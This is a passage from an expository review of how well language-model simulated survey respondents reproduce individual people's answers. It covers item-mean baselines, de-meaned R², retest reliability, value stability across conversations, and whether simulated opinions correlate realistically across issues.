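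Cronbach and Goldine Gleser (1953) pointed out in *Assessing Similarity between Profiles* that a single index of how similar two people's answers are does not show whether they differ in their average level, in their spread, or in which answers are high and which are low. Most people rate benevolence above power, so the value profiles of two strangers will usually correlate. In *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, Michael Furr (2008) removed this shared part by subtracting the average profile from both people's profiles before comparing them. He called what remained distinctive similarity.

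Ahn and colleagues apply this subtraction to language models.

### The item-mean baseline

Ahn and colleagues start with an item-mean baseline, which uses no information about the person and predicts each answer as the average of other people's answers to the same item. They divide the participants into five groups and calculate each person's baseline from the other four groups, so nobody's own answer affects their prediction. They convert answers to a scale from 0 to 100, and accuracy is usually 100 minus the absolute difference between prediction and answer.

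In the invented example below, a large survey has supplied the item means, and a model has predicted three people's answers from persona prompts.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Ana's answers | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| Ben's answers | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Carla's answers | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Model's predictions for Ana | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Model's predictions for Ben | 90 | 30 | 20 |
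| Model's predictions for Carla | 80 | 40 | 40 |

The item mean is off by 10 points on six of the nine answers and exactly right on the other three, so its accuracy is 93.3. The model is off by 10 points on eight answers, so its accuracy is 91.1. But the model puts the three people in the right order on every item, which the item mean cannot do. The model's accuracy is lower mainly because its predictions for everyone are 10 points too high on item 1 and 10 points too low on item 2.

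Cronbach's division shows the difference. The model's squared errors total 800, of which 600 come from misjudging the item means, 67 from misjudging people's general level, and 133 from misjudging who deviates on which item. For the baseline, the figures are 0, 67 and 533.

### De-meaned R²

To remove the shared part, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from both the answer and the prediction. If z_pi is person p's answer to item i, ẑ_pi is the prediction and z̄_i is the item mean, the two deviations are:

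d_pi = z_pi − z̄_i

d̂_pi = ẑ_pi − z̄_i

De-meaned R² is the squared correlation between d and d̂ over all person-item pairs. In the example, Ana's deviations are +10, +10 and −10, and the model's predicted deviations for her are +20, 0 and −20. Over all nine pairs the correlation is .77, so de-meaned R² is 59%. The baseline predicts zero deviation for everyone, so it explains none of the variance, despite its higher accuracy.

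The measure is a squared correlation, so a model can score 100% even if its predictions are all twice as extreme as they should be. A model that got everyone exactly backwards would also score 100%, because squaring hides the sign. Ahn and colleagues checked the signs when they analysed the deviations in more detail, and they were positive. Errors about item means still lower the score, because subtracting the human mean leaves them in d̂. Subtracting the model's own average for each item instead raises the score in the example from 59% to 89%.

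### Results in four datasets

Ahn and colleagues scored existing models on four public datasets. The first two, discussed earlier, are Twin-2K-500 and the new studies that Peng and colleagues ran with the same participants, which Ahn and colleagues call the Megastudy. The third is the 2016 American National Election Studies survey (ANES), for which they used old GPT-3 predictions of four items. The fourth, SocSci210, is a collection of 210 social science experiments. The model scored on it, Socrates, is a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on 170 of the experiments, and the SocSci210 results below come from the other 40.

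| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, model | Accuracy, item mean | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The definition of accuracy varies somewhat between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The item mean was more accurate than the model in every row, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The models captured a good deal about the items but missed how people differ on an item. In the Megastudy, the correlation between their average predictions and the human item means was .77.

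The ANES average combines four items with very different results. GPT-3's predictions explained 21% of the variance in ideology and 19% in party identification, but only 5% in political interest and 0.05% in patriotism, which is arguably the closest of the four to a value.

Ahn and colleagues tested whether the de-meaned R² of 4.4% reflects information specific to each person. They randomly reassigned each Megastudy participant's predictions to another participant in the same study, and repeated this 10,000 times. The score fell to 0.002% on average and never exceeded 0.036%, so the model does use something specific to each person, though the effect is weak.

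Other studies have found the same pattern with different methods. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), models predicted people's personality scores from their writing. Many predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population, so the paper concludes that a low average error is not in itself evidence that a model can predict individuals. GPT-4 was a partial exception. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports one item that 30 people answered with a mean of 2.07 and a standard deviation of 0.83. One model's mean was close, at 1.99, but the model had answered "2" in 552 of 560 attempts.

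### Stable signal and noise

A model might explain little of people's deviations because most of them are random. To test this, Ahn and colleagues used 49 items that Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. Each person had answered 37 of them because some items belonged to experiments with several versions.

Suppose Ana answers two items on two occasions. Both times, she scores 30 points above the mean for the first item and 10 points below the mean for the second. Her person signal is her average deviation, +10. Her person-by-item signal is what remains after subtracting that average: +20 on the first item and −20 on the second. Any change in her answers between the two occasions would count as noise.

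The full model divides person p's answer to item i on occasion t as follows:

z_pit = μ + τ_i + κ_it + θ_p + γ_pi + η_pt + ε_pit

Here μ is the overall average, τ_i is how far the item's mean lies from it, and κ_it is any shift in the item's mean between occasions. Only the other four terms differ between people, and their variances make up the total variance in deviations.

| Term | Meaning | Variance | Share |
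|---|---|---|---|
| θ_p | Person signal | 43.5 | 6.4% |
| γ_pi | Person-by-item signal | 370.7 | 54.8% |
| η_pt | Change in the person's average deviation between occasions | 8.7 | 1.3% |
| ε_pit | All other change | 253.9 | 37.5% |

The stable share is the sum of the person signal and the person-by-item signal, divided by the total:

(σ²_θ + σ²_γ) / (σ²_θ + σ²_γ + σ²_η + σ²_ε) = 61.2%

The retest ceiling is the highest de-meaned R² that a model can reach if noise is unrelated to its predictions. GPT-4.1-mini's 5.3% is about 9% of the ceiling, so most of the variation it missed was stable. People's own earlier answers would also fall short of the ceiling, because they contain noise too. They correlate at .612 with the later answers, which gives a de-meaned R² of about 37%, probably a more intuitive comparison for the model's score.

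The person-by-item signal is 8.5 times as large as the person signal. It matters even more for values than its size suggests, because Schwartz's correction for how people use the scale on a values questionnaire removes the person signal. The person-by-item signal therefore contains the order of someone's priorities.

### How much of the signal the models recover

Ahn and colleagues measure recovery separately for the two signals. They fit a simpler version of the variance model, without repeated occasions, to the human answers, to the predictions, and to the sum of the two. The covariance between answers and predictions within a component is then:

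cov = ½ [Var(z + ẑ) − Var(z) − Var(ẑ)]

Recovery is cov² divided by the product of the predictions' variance in that component and the total human variance in deviations. It is the share of that total, in percentage points, that the predictions explain through the component.

GPT-4.1-mini recovered 32% of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers recovered 88% and 58%, respectively. The 58% isn't separate evidence, because it follows almost directly from the table above (54.8 is 59% of the sum of 54.8 and 37.5), but it gives a sense of how well one imperfect answer predicts the next.

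Megastudy participants answered each question only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume that 61.2% of the variance in deviations was stable, as in Twin-2K-500. On that assumption, GPT-4.1 recovered 9.0% of the Megastudy's person-by-item signal. Answers to the Megastudy items could well be less stable. If only 30% of the variance were stable, the recovered share would rise to about 26%, and the model would still miss most of the signal.

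How much variance the predictions recovered in Twin-2K-500 depended heavily on the question. On ten items about people's own support for various policies, the predictions recovered 13.4 of the available 55.7 percentage points of variance through the person-by-item signal. On ten items asking people to estimate how much of the public supported the same policies, they recovered 1.5 of 33.9 points, and on the remaining 29 items, 0.4 of 49.7.

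A persona prompt can only help with an item if it contains information related to that item. Political affiliation is an obvious clue to someone's view of a policy, but it is hard to think of a personality score that would indicate how someone responds to a sunk cost. Ahn and colleagues caution, however, that this comparison can't show whether the records lack the relevant information or the model fails to use it.

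### Richer prompts and a regression for comparison

In the Megastudy, Ahn and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 persona prompts of increasing length, with the randomness of its answers set to zero. De-meaned R² was 0.1% with no information about the person, 2.2% with demographics, 2.5% with a psychological summary and 4.4% with the full record.

The 14 demographic facts recovered none of the person signal, and much of the gain from the full record of several hundred answers came from that signal. For the person-by-item signal, demographics already recovered 3.1 percentage points, and the full record added 1.2 points, for a total of 4.3.

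No other model did much better than GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.8%, GPT-5 2.2% and DeepSeek 3.4%. These runs used the usual randomness, which lowers the score, and GPT-4.1 scored 3.1% under the same condition. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step did not help once randomness was removed. All of these models are now more than a generation old.

To see how well participants' records could predict their deviations, Ahn and colleagues also trained a ridge regression, a linear regression that keeps its coefficients small to avoid fitting noise. For each item, they trained it on some participants' records and deviations, then used it to predict the deviations of participants outside the training data. Its de-meaned R² was 9.0% in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the language models' scores.

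The regression had an advantage because the language models never saw anyone's answers to the items they were predicting, so Ahn and colleagues treat it as a reference rather than a competitor. It still shows that the records contain more usable information than the models extracted. But 15.4% is only a quarter of the retest ceiling. A more flexible method might find more, but much of what is stable in these people's answers may not be in the records.

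### Fine-tuning widened the spread and lost the person

Ahn and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning, or further training on human answers, helps. They compared two fine-tuned models with the original versions. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier survey answers, and Twin-2K-500 had fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on data from 500 participants.

| | Megastudy, before | Megastudy, after | Twin-2K-500, before | Twin-2K-500, after |
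|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions relative to people's answers | 63% | 93% | 58% | 72% |
| Person-by-item signal recovered (percentage points) | 4.3 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with human item means | .77 | .59 | .70 | .29 |

Both models improved on a group-level measure of spread, but they became worse at representing individuals and at predicting the item means. The extra variation was mostly unrelated to the people it was supposed to describe. *Plausible but Not Valid* gives a small example of how this can happen. One model's answers to an item varied between simulated respondents, but almost entirely with a single detail in the persona prompt (a correlation of −.94). Among real people, the same detail was only weakly related to the answer (−.14).

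The fine-tuning in these studies was light or imperfect, and Peng and colleagues reported that their model followed instructions less well afterwards. SocSci210 offers a broader test. A version of Socrates trained to reproduce people's answers had a de-meaned R² of 7.6% on the experiments used in its training but 0.7% on new ones, where GPT-4o-mini scored 1.8% without that training.

Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model did much better, as did the one Jiang and colleagues trained on the World Values Survey, but both had learned from other people's answers to the same items they were later tested on. Fine-tuning seems to teach a model how certain items relate to certain facts about people, and so far there is little sign that what it learns carries over to new questions.

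### How high accuracy and weak correlations fit together

The first version of Park and colleagues' study reported that simulated respondents were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of about .2 between simulated and real answers. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies measured accuracy differently.

A model can raise its relative accuracy by predicting answers that most people share. Ahn and colleagues demonstrate this with Twin-2K-500, where the original evaluation had also looked favourable. In their reconstruction, GPT-4.1-mini reached 89.0% of people's retest accuracy, while predicting the average answer to each item reached 92.6%. In the latest version of Park's study, always choosing the most common answer scores 75%. According to Ahn and colleagues, *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) found that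 a model with no persona prompt got many items right by guessing the one dominant answer. Accuracy can also fail to improve when a model has more information about a person. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of Twin-2K-500 in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographics and 0.757 with up to 500 of the person's own answers, though the sample was too small to rule out a gain in correlation.

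Correlations can have the same problem. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's study calculated correlations across questions for each participant, while their own study calculated them across participants for each question. The item means alone can produce a high correlation across questions. In the example above, those means correlate at .98 or more with each person's three answers. According to Ahn and colleagues, Oded Netzer and Rajan Sambandam also separate differences between questions from differences between people on the same question in *Synthetic Data in Marketing Research* (2026). Ahn and colleagues extend the idea by using repeated answers to separate signal from noise.

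The Megastudy shows how much it matters whether correlations are calculated across people or across questions. Peng and colleagues report an average correlation of .197 across people. Ahn and colleagues found an average of .35 across questions for GPT-4.1 without randomness, while the average of other people's answers scored .42.

However, scoring doesn't explain everything. In the latest version of Park's study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, predictions from interviews and survey answers were 13.5 points more accurate than guessing the most common answer. That benchmark ignores the person, as does the item mean, which the models in all four of Ahn's datasets failed to beat. For items with ordered options, the correlation between the opinions behind simulated and real answers was .74 after correction for random variation in both. Squaring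 it gives 55%, so the predictions may have captured about half of the stable variation in opinions. This estimate depends on assumptions about how opinions turn into answers and is not the same quantity as de-meaned R², but it is far above the 9% in Twin-2K-500.

Park's records were closely related to the hidden questions, which probably explains much of the difference. Twin-2K-500 supports this explanation, since the model there recovered far more on policy views than on other items. Park's study also used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and nobody has run that model on the Megastudy to test how much it contributed.

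### Reproducing an effect without predicting who shows it

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* applies a similar subtraction to experiments. In an experiment with two conditions, a model could appear to predict individuals merely because both people and simulated respondents answer differently in each condition. The study therefore subtracts the average for each condition before calculating the correlation:

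ρ_T = Corr(Y − E[Y | T], Ŷ − E[Ŷ | T])

Across 12 experimental comparisons from Twin-2K-500, the median correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions within the same condition was .028. In one experiment, changing how a choice was framed shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the simulated answers by 0.94. The model reproduced the framing effect reasonably well, but the correlation was .003, so its predictions gave practically no indication of who would answer higher or lower than others who saw the same version. In another experiment, the correlation was .26, the highest of the 12, but the simulated effect went in the wrong direction.

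Democrats and Republicans in the study also rated each other and guessed how the other side would rate them. This was a more favourable case because party membership is directly relevant to these questions. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation of six models, at .22.

When researchers combine predictions with real answers to estimate an average, the squared correlation between them is roughly the largest possible proportional reduction in sampling variance. A correlation of .26 therefore improves the estimate by at most as much as adding about 7% more participants. A study that has recruited only 90% of its planned sample would need a correlation of at least .32 to make up the shortfall, however many simulated respondents it added.

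### What other evaluations left out

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on using language models in place of human participants, and sorted the 52 that supported the practice and had data by level of fidelity. Only six of those 52 tested predictions for individuals, and none of the six compared its predictions with the item mean. The other 25 papers were nine that supported the practice without data and 16 critiques.

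Ahn and colleagues counted a paper as a test of individuals only if it scored several answers from each participant separately, so they classed some papers about personalisation as testing only the item mean. Their pool also leaves out some of the field, including Jiang and colleagues' work on the World Values Survey, which did report a most-common-answer baseline. Park's study has since added such a baseline.

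At least one of the six left the baseline out deliberately. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) predicted later answers of 6,276 members of the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey, from their earlier ones. Ahn and colleagues report that it excluded majority answers because calculating them requires the hidden human answers. This objection is reasonable, since a model that predicts answers to a new question has to estimate the item mean, while the baseline takes it from people who have already answered. A model that comes within three points of the real item mean could be quite useful to a researcher deciding whether to run a survey at all.

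The baseline shows how high a score is possible without any information about the person, so a model's score should be compared with it even if nobody could have used the baseline in practice. Other comparisons avoid giving one side extra data. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) recommends comparing simulated respondents with the model's own average forecast as well as with other people's answers. The reassignment test is fairer still, because it compares a model's predictions with the same predictions attached to other people.

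One can also give the model the item means it lacks, by correcting its predictions so that their average on each item matches the item mean. In the example, this raises its accuracy from 91.1 to 97.8, well above the baseline. The gain in real data would be much smaller. In the Megastudy, the correction raises GPT-4.1's de-meaned R² from 4.4% to 5.7%. Even with the best possible scaling, adding its predicted deviations to the item means would reduce the typical error (the root mean squared error) by only about 3%.

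The choice of questions is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in values. Of the 49 items behind the 61.2% and the "tenth", 21 come from experiments in which participants saw different versions of a question, and 20 concern policies. Ten of the policy items cover people's own views, and the other ten cover other people's views. A values questionnaire would probably look more like the items on people's own views, where the model recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal.

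## Whether a simulated person gives the same answers twice

Ahn and colleagues used people's repeated answers to separate stable deviations from noise. Researchers can also give a simulated respondent the same items twice. If the answers change for no good reason, a single answer is weak evidence of how the model represents the person.

The two occasions can differ in several ways:

- not at all, so that only the randomness in how a model picks its words can change the answer
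- in the wording or language of the item or the persona prompt
- in the order or format of the answer options
- in what came before the item, such as a conversation on another topic
- in the version of the model

A good result on one of these tests doesn't imply a good result on the others. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks its most probable option, so it repeats its answer to an identical prompt almost perfectly. We learn nothing about the person from this repetition, because it results from the temperature setting. The model may still change its answer when the order of the options is reversed.

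### Reliability as a share of variance

For simulated respondents, reliability is the share of the variance in answers to an item that lies between persons. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, calculate it as follows:

reliability = Var(m_r) / (Var(m_r) + mean of v_r)

Here m_r is simulated respondent r's average answer over many repetitions, and v_r is the variance of r's answers around that average. The result equals the expected correlation between two runs.

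Suppose Ana's simulated respondent answers 5 and 6 equally often, and Ben's answers 3 and 4 equally often. Their averages are 5.5 and 3.5, which have a variance of 1, and each respondent's answers have a variance of 0.25. Reliability is 1/(1 + 0.25), or .80. If Ben's respondent answered 4 and 5 instead, the noise would be the same, but the averages would be only one point apart and reliability would fall to .50.

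Reliability depends on how much the personas differ as well as on how random the model is. If two personas always answered 5, each would repeat itself perfectly, but reliability would be undefined because there would be no variation in their answers.

Low reliability also limits accuracy. If the noise is unrelated to real people's answers, the correlation between simulated and real answers can't exceed the square root of the reliability. In Wang's simulation, 95% of the variance within countries was random, so reliability was about .05 and the correlation within countries could not have exceeded about .22.

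### Repeating the identical prompt

More detailed personas and newer models have given much higher figures. *Answering the persona, not the person* gave GPT-5-mini 31 facts about each of 1,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, including how they had rated various values. The model then answered 15 attitude questions three times with identical prompts. Reliability averaged .83, ranging from .65 for interest in politics to .95 for personal responsibility for the climate.

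Interest in politics had the lowest reliability but the highest exact agreement, with 92% of repeated answers identical. In the main study, the model described 89% of the simulated respondents as "quite interested". Most answers were therefore bound to match when repeated, but they hardly distinguished one respondent from another.

*Plausible but Not Valid* reports a similar test in which 31 models answered questionnaires about work 20 times for each of 30 employees. Reliability ranged from .52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to .93 for four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a median of .87. For 23 models, reliability was at least .78, a published figure for people.

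Bang and colleagues tested two open models on a survey of US political opinions. They described each respondent by six demographic and political facts and adjusted the models' answers to match the survey's totals within each party. Reliability was 52% of the human level for Qwen3.8-27B and 98% for Gemma 4. Part of the gap between Qwen and GPT-5-mini may come from the prompts, because the 31 facts given to GPT-5-mini distinguish personas more than six do.

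### Values after a change of topic

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of whether the values that models express stay the same across contexts. It tested 21 models from six families, including Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5. The persona prompts named 60 characters from J. R. R. Tolkien's fiction, such as Gandalf, and 50 famous people, such as Marilyn Monroe.

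Each test began with a conversation between the simulated persona and a second copy of the model, which played a human user. The user opened with one of five fixed messages: a request for a joke, a chess move, a sentence to check for grammar, a question about the Battle of Hastings, or an invitation to write a poem together. After three more messages, the user presented one question from the 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers asked each question separately after the same conversation, so no answer could influence another. They took the model's most probable option as its answer.

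Kovač and colleagues calculated two kinds of stability from these answers. One, rank-order stability, is whether the personas keep their order on a given value. For tradition, for example, they ranked the personas by how much each valued it after the chess conversation, ranked them again after the joke, and correlated the two rankings. They then averaged this correlation over every pair of topics and all ten values.

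Ipsative stability is the degree to which one person's values keep their order of importance across conversations. If a model playing Gandalf ranks benevolence above power after talking about chess, it should still do so after telling a joke. To measure this, one correlates a single persona's rankings of the ten values from different conversations.

The best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, had a rank-order stability of .43 for the fictional characters and .50 for the famous people. The two versions of GPT-3.5 scored .20 and .15 for the fictional characters, and the Llama 2 models showed little stability. Kovač and colleagues cite .57 for children questioned at ages 10 and 12, and .66 for adults questioned at 20 and 28. This comparison gives the models an advantage, because a person's values should change more over several years than a simulated person's should after a few messages about chess.

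Ipsative stability was higher. Without any persona, Mixtral reached .84 and Qwen-72B .73, compared with .66 for the children and .59 for the young adults. The researchers do not conclude that these models have human-level stability, because the human participants' circumstances had changed much more than the models' had.

When Kovač and colleagues extended Mixtral's conversations as fictional characters from 3 to 43 messages, rank-order stability fell from .42 to .15, while ipsative stability stayed about the same. Each character still had consistent priorities, but the characters' value profiles had become more alike as they moved towards the profile Mixtral gave with no persona.

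The personas' choices in invented situations were often unstable too. The highest rank-order stability was .68 for how much time famous people would devote to religious practices, .31 for how many coins fictional characters would give a beggar, and .16 for what they would do with a lost bag of gold. In the more stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence tended to give more to the beggar, but the correlation was below .3 even for Mixtral.

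### Newer models

Several newer models are much more stable. The Flowers team's follow-up to this study, *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, reports a rank-order stability of .81 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B. Stability still varies widely between models. Llama 3.1 scored .76 with 70 billion parameters and .55 with 8 billion, and Phi-4 scored only .10.

According to the Flowers team, the leaderboard's method differs from the original in that it uses new personas, gives most of them different topics from one another, and adds longer texts from Reddit. Mixtral scored only .28 under these conditions, so the new test is probably harder, which makes the high scores more impressive.

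A figure of .81 is well above those for the children and young adults, but Schwartz's retests of students a few weeks apart, which gave .62 to .88, are a fairer comparison. By that standard, personas' positions on a value are about as stable in the best models on the leaderboard as people's are. However, even the most stable model's answers did not meet the usual threshold for fitting the structure of Schwartz's theory.

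*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models played people with strong, moderate or weak symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and filled in a questionnaire about those symptoms, not about values, scored from 0 to 36. A control condition had no persona. The researchers repeated each combination of model, persona and prompt wording 50 times.

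Differences between personas accounted for 92.3% of the variance in scores, the choice of model for 0.3% and the wording of the persona prompt for 0.5%. Most of the rest was variation between runs. But the three personas were designed to be far apart, with average scores of 1, 19 and 29. Two real people with moderately different values would be harder to distinguish.

The small share of variation attributed to wording is also misleading. Describing the moderate persona with numerical ratings instead of words lowered its average score from 21.1 to 15.1, a larger difference than the typical variation between runs. The same change in wording raised the strong persona's score by about 2 points. The statistical model allowed only for wording effects that were the same for every persona, so it counted most of these differences as unexplained variation.

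In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had the models hold 18-turn conversations and fill in the questionnaire after turns 6, 12 and 18. Average scores for the three personas changed by at most 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18. Three language models also rated the symptoms visible in the conversations, and their ratings fell by 3.5 points for the strong persona and 2.4 for the moderate one. Repeating a questionnaire can therefore miss a change in how a simulated person comes across in conversation.

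### Wording, format and language

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much the way a question is presented affects measured cultural alignment, meaning how closely a model's answers match a culture's views. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA at a temperature of zero. They reversed the order of the answer options and varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text.

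On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. Two researchers could therefore disagree about which country a model resembles just because they listed the options differently.

Khan and colleagues also had the models judge 600 pairs of job application letters. The letters in each pair had similar content but expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly altered the models' preferences on five of six cultural dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly altered them on three, and so did changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach.

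Khan and colleagues' clearest example concerns an earlier finding by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o also showed such preferences when Khan and colleagues made it choose between lives in different countries, but when they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. The model may still have preferences, since its training may have taught it to choose the neutral option on sensitive questions. But a conclusion about its values needs to hold in both formats.

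The five models are no longer current, and Khan and colleagues say their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. The consequences for simulated individuals are also less clear, because a new format that raises everyone's answer by one point would change the item mean but not the order of the respondents.

A simulated person's answers can also change with the language of the questionnaire. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, simulated employees answered the same questionnaires in Lithuanian and English. The average answer to an item differed by 0.26 points between the languages, about five times as much as between two identical runs. A respondent's answers in the two languages correlated at .89 across items, so items that got high answers in one language mostly got them in the other. That correlation does not measure whether respondents ranked in the same order on each item in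 both languages.

Rewording an item seems to affect the order of the respondents. When Bang and colleagues repeated their test with reworded questions, reliability fell for every type of persona. With their own method, which gives each simulated respondent extra fixed opinions, it fell from 95% to 90% of the human level on Qwen and from 124% to 101% on Gemma. A test that only repeats identical prompts will therefore make simulated respondents look more stable than they are.

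### Changes to the model

Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, which could alter a simulated respondent between two stages of a study. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports a check for this, in which the researchers repeated questions from an earlier stage. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer in 69.9% of cases, compared with 70.5% in their separate test of identical prompts, so there was no sign that the model had changed.

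Kovač and colleagues found that the later of two GPT-3.5 versions was slightly but consistently less stable across topics. This finding doesn't show whether both versions gave a persona the same values. A researcher who replaces a model midway through a study would need to test that by running the same personas on both models.

### People's consistency as the yardstick

People sometimes change their answers when a survey is repeated, so a simulated panel should not aim for perfect repetition. In the survey that Bang and colleagues used, people's answers crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases over ten days. With Qwen, the rate was 14.9% to 18.1% for the usual types of persona, so a simulated panel would show about twice as much change as the real one. That range includes methods meant to make respondents more varied, such as raising the temperature, which also made each respondent less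 consistent.

Gemma's simulated respondents had the opposite problem, changing sides in only 0.4% of cases with the researchers' own method. A panel that stable would show almost none of the ordinary change in people's opinions.

How consistently people repeat their answers depends on the time between the two surveys. Over ten days, changed answers mostly reflect uncertainty and carelessness, while over two years they also reflect real changes of mind. Bang and colleagues therefore treat the measured human consistency as a lower bound on how consistently people answer at one point in time. A model that predicts a person's present values can reasonably be more consistent than this, but one that simulates the person over several years needs its answers to change in the same direction as the person's.

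### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Suppose a model gives Gandalf, Sauron and every other persona the same ranking of values, with benevolence first and power last, in every conversation. Its ipsative stability is perfect, but it represents no differences between the personas. Rank-order stability guards against this because it requires the personas to differ consistently, though the differences don't have to be correct. Model B in the first section, which assigned most answers to the wrong people, could have a reliability of 1 if it made the same mistakes every time.

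Studies of fictional characters can't detect such mistakes, because nobody knows how Gandalf would fill in a values questionnaire. *Plausible but Not Valid* compared models' answers with those of real people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most reliable of the 37 models, but its answers were the least similar overall to the human data. The similarity score covered both the distribution of answers and the relations between them.

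In *Answering the persona, not the person*, GPT-5-mini's answers had a reliability of .83 across runs but a correlation of only .26 with the answers of the people described in the prompts. Without noise between runs, the correlation would be an estimated .29 (.26 divided by the square root of .83). A regression trained on human answers reached .44 using the same facts about each person. Most of the model's error was therefore the same from run to run, so averaging more runs would not remove it.

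The variation between runs also cannot represent the differences between real people with the same profile. It was only 12% as large as the variation in human answers that the 31 facts did not explain, and it was random, so it was unrelated to the person being simulated.

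## Whether a simulated person's answers fit together

People's answers to different questions tend to be correlated. For example, someone who puts tradition first is less likely than others to seek novelty, and a realistic simulated population should show the same pattern. Most group-level tests can't detect this pattern because they treat each item separately, and asking the same item twice doesn't reveal it either.

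Suppose 100 people and two sets of 100 simulated respondents say whether tradition and novelty matter to them:

| | Both matter | Only tradition | Only novelty | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 | −.6 |
| Model F | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Model G | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | .6 |

In every row, 50 respondents value tradition and 50 value novelty, so both models match the human distribution of each item exactly. But among human respondents who value tradition, 20% also value novelty, compared with 80% in Model G. A researcher who used Model G to study how the two values are related would reach the opposite of the right conclusion.

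### Comparing correlations

To test whether simulated answers fit together the way people's do, researchers calculate the correlation between every pair of items for people and for simulated respondents, then compare the two sets. They need to check both the pattern and the strength of the correlations, because if every correlation is twice as strong in the simulation, the pattern matches perfectly but the strength is wrong.

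The way researchers ask questions limits how well a simulated person's answers can fit together. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out that most earlier studies put each question to the model separately. Among simulated respondents with the same persona prompt, answers to different questions then correlate only by chance, so any other correlation has to come from differences between prompts. *Probable but Not Valid* compares the correlations among GPT-6 Luna's answers to 68 questionnaire items with the human ones. The pattern similarity was .57 when the model wrote all its answers in a single text and .34 when an interface returned separate probabilities for each item, though the prompts and other settings also differed.

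Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer like members of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They either gave it a persona prompt or used OpinionGPT, which consists of versions of Phi-3 fine-tuned on posts from Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions. On 193 World Values Survey items, fine-tuning produced answer distributions closer to the human ones than persona prompts did for eight of the ten groups.

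Persona prompts did slightly better than fine-tuning on the pattern of correlations, with a similarity of .158 compared with .090. Neither method came close to the similarity of .999 between two random halves of the human sample. The typical error in a correlation was slightly smaller for fine-tuning (.64, against .68), so the advantage of persona prompts depends on the measure.

These correlations also don't describe individuals. Williams and colleagues asked each question separately 500 times per group, so no simulated respondent had a full set of answers. They calculated the correlations across the ten groups' average answers. Robinson's work on literacy showed that such correlations can have the opposite sign to correlations across individuals.

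### Opinions that go together too well

Bang and colleagues compared correlations across respondents. They started from a long-standing finding in political science that most people form opinions issue by issue, and only those who follow politics closely hold consistently liberal or conservative views. Their human data came from three US surveys: one on five policy issues, the 2024 General Social Survey, and one on federal spending. The persona prompts gave each respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

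The table shows each simulated figure divided by the corresponding human figure. The correlations are between opinions on different issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care.

| Model and survey | Correlation between issues | Variance explained by party | Spread within parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, policy | 1.7 | 3.2 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, General Social Survey | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
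| Qwen3.8-27B, spending | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 4, policy | 2.8 | 4.3 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4, General Social Survey | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4, spending | 2.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, policy | 4.6 | 7.6 | 0.41 |

Simulated people's opinions on different issues were therefore 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. Sampling error can't account for this, because the same ratios between two human samples were at most 1.08 and 1.20.

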